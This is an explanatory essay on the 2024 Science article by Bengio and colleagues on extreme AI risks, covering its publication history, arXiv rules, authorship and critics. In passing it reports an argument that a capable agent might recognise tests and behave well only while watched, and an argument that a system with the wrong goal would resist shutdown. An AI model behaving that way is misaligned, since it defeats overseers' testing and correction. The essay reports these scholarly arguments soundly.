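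Twenty months later, a smaller group that included Maharaj and Krueger published *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a Policy Forum article based on the report. The mechanisms came from the report, so the article's main contribution was to condense them into three pages for busy readers. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, lengthened their October paper before it appeared in *Science*.

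*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) seems to have had no public draft. *Science* published it on 5 April 2024, 45 days before the article on extreme risks, and its five authors included Bengio, Hadfield and Russell. It concerns AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn a high reward, and especially agents that can plan far ahead. The authors argue that if such an agent is capable enough, no test of it can be both safe and useful. The agent might recognise the test and behave well until it is over, and a test realistic enough to fool it might let it do real damage. They concluded that governments should not allow developers to build such agents.

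Michael Cohen, the first author, had already made the technical case with two colleagues in *AI Magazine* in 2022. The *Science* article turned that case into a proposal for regulators. Because the article had no preprint, the journal also decided when the public could first read the proposal, unlike the paper on extreme risks, which first appeared as a preprint.

Dawn Song co-wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in July 2025. Most of the same group had put an earlier version on a website in 2024, so they too went public before going to the journal. On the website, they mainly called on researchers and policymakers to agree on what evidence was needed. In *Science*, they said more about how governments could help produce it, for example by making companies disclose more about their safety practices and by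 protecting outside researchers who test AI models.

These articles suggest that the authors also chose *Science* because several of them knew the Policy Forum and had reason to think its editors would be interested. Maharaj and Krueger had seen a preprint become an article there two years before the October release. By the spring of 2024, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell had two articles going through the journal at about the same time. The other motives may also have applied, but familiarity would explain why the authors picked this journal over *Nature* or a policy journal.

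### Could the October paper go on arXiv first today?

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has been stricter about computer science review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a point of view. According to its notice, *Attention Authors* (2025), these must be "accepted at a journal or a conference and complete successful peer review" before arXiv will consider them.

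Authors have to send arXiv proof that a computer science review or position paper has passed peer review. In a passage quoted by the technology news site 404 Media, arXiv said that papers without this proof "will be likely to be rejected". 404 Media's subtitle overstated the rule by saying that arXiv "will no longer accept" such papers, because those that have passed peer review can still be submitted.

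ArXiv attributed the change to a surge in papers that were quick to write with AI and reported no new research. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references. It also described the change as firmer enforcement of existing rules. Its general guidance, *Policies for specific content types*, lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research and "very short work" as content it typically does not accept. Moderators had sometimes made exceptions for reviews of academic interest by well-known researchers. They may have made a similar exception for the October paper, a short policy argument by some of the best-known people in the field.

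The October paper would very probably count as a position paper, because it contains no experiment or new data and much of its text is about what governments and companies should do. Computers and Society is part of arXiv's computer science section, so the rule would apply.

The best argument for arXiv accepting the October paper is that, according to the AI news site The Decoder, the change doesn't affect research papers on the social impact of technology. The paper was about that subject, but its call for companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety is hard to describe as research. A survey of how companies test their models would qualify. A moderator could still accept the paper, since such papers are only "likely to be rejected", but moderators probably have little discretion because arXiv introduced the rule to save its volunteers from judging these papers one by one.

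The authors could also try another section of arXiv. The notice covers only computer science, although arXiv said other sections might follow if they had the same problem. This might not work, since moderators can move a paper to the category where they think it belongs.

ArXiv has tightened its rules twice more in 2026, but neither change would have made much difference to this paper. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a one-year suspension. On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026.

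The monthly limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, so a group of 24 could easily find a member who hadn't reached it. The blogger was unsure whether replacements count towards the limit. ArXiv limits replacements only after the fifth version, and this paper had three.

If arXiv turned the paper down today, the authors could still release it before a summit by posting it on their own website, which was enough to get coverage from TIME and Reuters in 2023. They could also use another archive, such as SSRN, which is popular with lawyers and economists. That would probably be wise if they planned to submit to *Science*, because the journal prefers preprint servers.

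Without arXiv, the loss would be greater for anyone trying to trace how the text changed. ArXiv preserves the November version with a date that the authors can't change. If they had posted the paper only on a website, they could have replaced the October text with the November one and left no public record of the changes.

Some AI conferences now review position papers, which gives authors another way to meet arXiv's condition. But conference review takes months, so a group that finished writing in mid-October could not have had a decision before governments met on 1 November.

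Under today's rule, the first version on arXiv would therefore most likely be the accepted manuscript of May 2024. *Science* doesn't have to send a Policy Forum article to referees, and arXiv asks for proof of peer review as well as acceptance, so an article that only the editors had read might not qualify. This one did go to referees, and the authors could presumably have used the journal's letters to show it. In 2023, they could post a policy argument on arXiv before any journal had accepted it. A similar group today would probably need a journal or conference to accept the paper first, which makes publication in *Science* worth more to them than it was to Bengio and colleagues.

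## What "consensus" and "peer reviewed" mean for this article

The University of Oxford called the *Science* article by Bengio and colleagues "an expert consensus paper", and its repository record labels it "Peer reviewed". Both descriptions are accurate but could mislead readers, because there is no general agreement with the article among AI researchers, and independent experts have not confirmed its claims.

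### Three meanings of consensus

"Consensus" can mean that a paper's authors agree with one another, that most researchers in a field agree, or that a group has reached agreement through a formal procedure. The article is a consensus only among its authors, and they used the word in that sense. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the accepted manuscript, "In this short consensus paper, we describe extreme risks", and in one of the October abstracts they "express a consensus" of their own.

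Every co-authored paper is a consensus in this sense, so the word is informative only if readers would expect the authors to disagree. That is partly true here, because senior researchers in China and the United States do not often sign the same demands to their governments.

Showing that a field agrees requires finding out what people outside the author list think, for example by surveying researchers. The article's 25 authors did not do this, and their abstract describes a "lack of consensus" about how to manage extreme risks. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published the same month with Bengio as chair, described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science" and aimed to separate the points on which experts agreed from those on which they differed. More than a year later, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus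 on AI policy* (2025), which cites the *Science* article, proposed that one of the largest AI conferences work to form such a consensus, which suggests that the field did not already have one.

The Delphi method is a common formal procedure for establishing consensus. Organisers put the same questions to a panel of experts several times, and after each round the experts see a summary of the group's answers and can change their own. The organisers should decide beforehand how much agreement counts as consensus. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts, almost eleven times as many people as signed the *Science* article. A Delphi study can also record how many experts disagreed, whereas a list of authors leaves out anyone who disagreed strongly enough not to sign.

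Governments can also commission an assessment. More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. Bengio chaired this report too. In *Science*, he and his co-authors claimed that the costs of being unprepared for AI "far outweigh those of premature preparation". In the executive summary of the 2026 report, the writers instead described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious harm, and did not say which was worse.

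The two differ partly because the report was meant to summarise evidence, while the article was meant to argue for a policy. But it is also much easier to get 24 co-authors to agree on a phrase like "far outweigh" than to get experts from 30 countries to do so.

Agreement is easier on a narrower subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims to summarise points of agreement among researchers across the world, and it concentrates on what scientists should study. It adds that a lack of scientific progress might not be the main obstacle to managing the risks. Researchers would probably agree on the nine research problems in the *Science* article, but they would find it much harder to agree on licensing and the one-third spending target.

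### How the 25 came to agree

There seems to be no public account of how the organisers chose the authors, who turned them down, or how the group settled disagreements. The closest is the co-author's comment under a copy of the October text by Bengio and colleagues. The comment covers the authors' standing, location and employers, but not the range of their opinions. If the organisers mainly invited people who were already worried, which would have been natural for a paper like this, the authors' agreement is weak evidence of what others think.

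The authors differed in what worried them most, according to their quotations in the University of Oxford's release. Yuval Noah Harari warned that AI might "endanger the survival of our species". Philip Torr thought AI's benefits would outweigh the downsides if people were careful, and named control of society by governments and industry as one of the biggest immediate risks. Sheila McIlraith wanted countries to agree to restrict the development and use of AI, as they have for nuclear weapons. Frank Hutter wanted "more research on AI, not less" and a low barrier for academics working on less capable open-source systems.

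These positions are compatible, but knowing one of them would not let someone guess the others. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measures for different reasons. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended it for AI policy in 2021, as a way for people worried about present harms to work with people worried about future ones. It works well for a list of proposals, but the 25 signatures are not evidence of a shared estimate of the danger, and the article does not give one.

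### Did Daniel Kahneman approve the article?

Kahneman died almost eight weeks before publication. The LessWrong reader who questioned his authorship objected that, by the standards of scientific publishing, nobody who could not consent to the final text should be an author. The reader did not know what had changed since Kahneman's death and thought the article might now contain things he would not have endorsed.

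The co-author answered that Kahneman had approved all the substantial content before the editors commented. Readers then pointed out that authorship can mean contributing to a paper or endorsing it. One of them argued that someone who did serious work should keep the credit, but that a footnote should warn that he might not endorse everything in the final version.

The same question came up under another LessWrong post, which announced the article. Someone, evidently a co-author, answered that they had looked into the norms and found that including Kahneman was standard, especially since, as far as they remembered, the other authors had not approved the final edits either.

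That argument supports Kahneman's place on the paper by weakening everyone else's endorsement. If the memory is correct, perhaps only the two corresponding authors approved the printed wording before publication, and the other 22 living authors were in nearly the same position as Kahneman. Unlike him, they could read the article on 20 May and object to it or endorse it. None seems to have objected, and several praised it in public.

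How much this matters depends on the passage. The policy proposals hardly changed in the final edit, so it is fair to say that all 25 authors supported them. The account of the risks lost almost half its words, probably after Kahneman's death, and the reason given for why organisations might hand control to AI changed from competition to efficiency. That change concerns how organisations make decisions, a subject closer to Kahneman's field than almost anything else in the article. He might well have accepted it, but he probably died before anyone could ask him.

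Publishing standards differ on what an author has to approve. The strictest common rule comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires "final approval of the version to be published". Jung, Boutros and colleagues (2022) noted in *Perish and publish* that no dead author can meet all of the ICMJE's criteria, because one is a commitment to help resolve later questions about the work.

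The *Science* journals are less strict. Science Journals' *Authorship* requires each author to have approved the submitted version and any "substantially modified version" that involves their contribution. McNutt, Bradford and colleagues, one of whom worked at the *Science* journals, had recommended nearly the same wording to all journals in *Transparency in authors’ contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication* (2018).

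COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, discussed an author who died after a journal had accepted the paper. Its forum thought keeping the author's name on the paper was reasonable because the author had seen the final accepted version. The journal ICB asks for a co-author who has died to have approved a manuscript "very close to the submitted version".

| Standard | What the author should have approved | Kahneman |
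|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | The version to be published | Does not meet it |
| Science Journals | The submitted version and any substantially modified one | Meets it, unless the final edits were substantial |
| COPE's case | The final accepted version | Probably does not match it |
| ICB | A text very close to the submitted version | Meets it |

So the co-authors' choice was defensible under the rules that applied to them. The defense is weaker if cutting 45% of the account of the risks counts as a substantial modification, because under the rule every living author whose contribution it affected should then have approved the text again.

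Kahneman's co-authors also disclosed his death in the acknowledgements. *What to do in the case of an author passing away*, a German research integrity guide from Wissenschaftliche Integrität, recommends noting an author's death in the publication, such as in the acknowledgements. Jung and colleagues found 5,477 biomedical papers published after the deaths of 1,439 authors. Of the papers they could check, 53% were first submitted to a journal after the author died, and fewer than half mentioned the death in the acknowledgements.

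Some readers also doubted that Kahneman had contributed much. McNutt and colleagues call it guest authorship when people are credited because of their stature, without contributing substantively. There is no evidence that this happened here, and his co-authors thanked him for "remarkable contributions to this paper". But the manuscript does not say which author did what, so readers can't check what Kahneman or most of the others contributed.

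### What referees can check in a policy argument

Ruhl and colleagues expected the editing and review of Policy Forum articles to lead to clear writing and "use of reliable science". That is reasonable to expect of an article's evidence, because referees can check the sources, correct factual errors, notice when a conclusion doesn't follow, and point out omissions. But they have no special way of knowing what will happen in ten years or how much risk a society should accept. Four sentences from the accepted manuscript by Bengio and colleagues illustrate this limit.

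The authors estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. They cite two sources for this factual claim: a 2022 report that Ashwin Acharya, one of the 25 authors, co-wrote for a research centre, and an online almanac of research trends. A referee can open both and ask what they count as safety, since including every paper on making AI more reliable would give a much higher share than counting only work on loss of control. The authors consulted the almanac in February 2024, when they were probably responding to referees, so a referee may have asked for this figure.

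Another sentence is an argument from precedent. Developers who had to show that their systems are acceptably safe would be following best practice in aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies make safety cases. A referee can check whether the precedents exist and how widely they apply. The source for medical devices, for instance, is American guidance on infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs to patients. It shows that regulators have used safety cases for one kind of device, but the sentence is about medical devices in general. A referee can also ask whether a method that works for pumps would work for AI, but that is a matter of judgement.

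The third sentence is the forecast that AI might outperform people in many critical fields "within the current decade or the next", which means by the end of 2039. The authors give no source for it. A referee could have asked for one, because researchers had already surveyed experts about when they expected such systems, but a survey would only have shown that other people made the same forecast. The wording is also hard to prove wrong, since the authors only ask readers to "take seriously the possibility". AI has become much more capable since 2024, which makes the forecast look more plausible, but no referee could have known that it would.

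The fourth is the demand that companies and public funders spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The reference given for it is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper about research problems. That paper supports the need for the work but not the choice of one-third over one-fifth or one-half, although the citation could make the figure look sourced. A referee can point this out, but the right fraction depends on how useful more safety research would be, which nobody had measured, and on how much progress elsewhere people would give up to get it. Gillian Hadfield, one of the authors, told Oxford that one-third "should be the minimum". Someone who expected AI to cure diseases soon and thought disaster unlikely could read the same evidence and call one-third far too much.

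Peer review is therefore a good reason to trust the publication figures, some reason to trust the comparison with aviation, and almost no reason to accept the forecast or the spending target. Readers who want to rely on the forecast or the target have to decide whether they trust the authors' judgement.

### What the critics say

Referees can also ask authors to deal with objections, and AAAS has told Policy Forum authors to acknowledge other views. Whether the printed article does so depends on how strictly one reads that instruction. Its authors admit that nobody knows how long the missing capabilities will take to develop, and they designed several proposals to work despite disagreement about timing. They do not mention anyone who thinks that the extreme risks are imaginary or that present harms should come first. The only obvious critic of the article's premise in the manuscript's 95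 references is Yann LeCun, probably the best-known sceptic, who appears as a co-author of a survey on how language models use tools.

*Science* does not seem to have published any letters in reply to the article, and most critics were responding to the wider warnings of 2023. Some reject the premise that AI poses an extreme risk. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded an online teaching company, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Bengio and Hinton but struggled "to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk for our extinction". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes Meredith Whittaker, who called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Melanie Mitchell, who called it "just science fiction" in a debate with Bengio.

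Häggström, a mathematician who says his own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, answers that a moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920. This shows that the label proves nothing, though much science fiction has never come true. His better argument explains why a system with the wrong goal would resist control, which the *Science* article says little about. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a sufficiently capable one would have reason to avoid being switched off. Häggström admits that this is not a proof, and a sceptic can still doubt that real systems will pursue goals that single-mindedly.

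Bengio has replied to such doubts at length. In an early reply, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, from July 2024, he argued that as long as nobody can rule the danger out, uncertainty is itself a reason for precaution. Much of the disagreement is about this step, since Ng wants to see how the disaster would happen before worrying about it. LeCun and others who fear overregulation also point out that precautionary rules can delay useful technology.

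Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but want to deal with present harms first. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence. Two of its authors, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, were core members of Mila, Bengio's own institute, so there was no consensus even there. Häggström also cites an article by Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, as an example of the complaint that talk of extreme risks "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". *Science* had published Stilgoe's article five issues before the one by Bengio and colleagues, so regular readers could find the opposing view in the journal, though not in the Bengio article itself.

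The 25 authors replied that the choice is not "either/or", but that passage was not published. Some evidence supports their view. Häggström describes a study by Erich Grunewald, who used several measures and found that attention to present harms grew during the rest of 2023, after that spring's warnings. In another researcher's experiment, people who had read about extreme risks became more willing to support work on present harms. Neither result is conclusive, since ChatGPT was drawing attention to every aspect of AI in 2023.

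Money may work differently from attention, because a research council with a fixed budget can't fund everything. *Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, 2025) argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers have fewer resources. It also cites signs that progress in AI had slowed. Those signs have not held up, but the argument about resources doesn't depend on them. The one-third target covers "ethical use" as well as safety, so some of the money would go to present harms, but the authors don't say how to divide it.

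Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with the article in another way. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which was powerful but took decades to change the economy because people and organisations adapt slowly. They expect people to remain in control and would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than limit who can build powerful systems. They think licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies and so create new weaknesses.

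Narayanan and Kapoor have more in common with the 25 authors than the titles suggest, since both groups want better incident reporting and stronger defences against misuse. The 25 authors could answer that the strictest rules in the *Science* article would apply only to exceptionally capable systems, so those rules might never take effect if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system's abilities in the laboratory reveal much about the danger it poses in the world. If they are right, a rule triggered by a certain level of capability could restrict a harmless system and miss a dangerous use of a weaker one.
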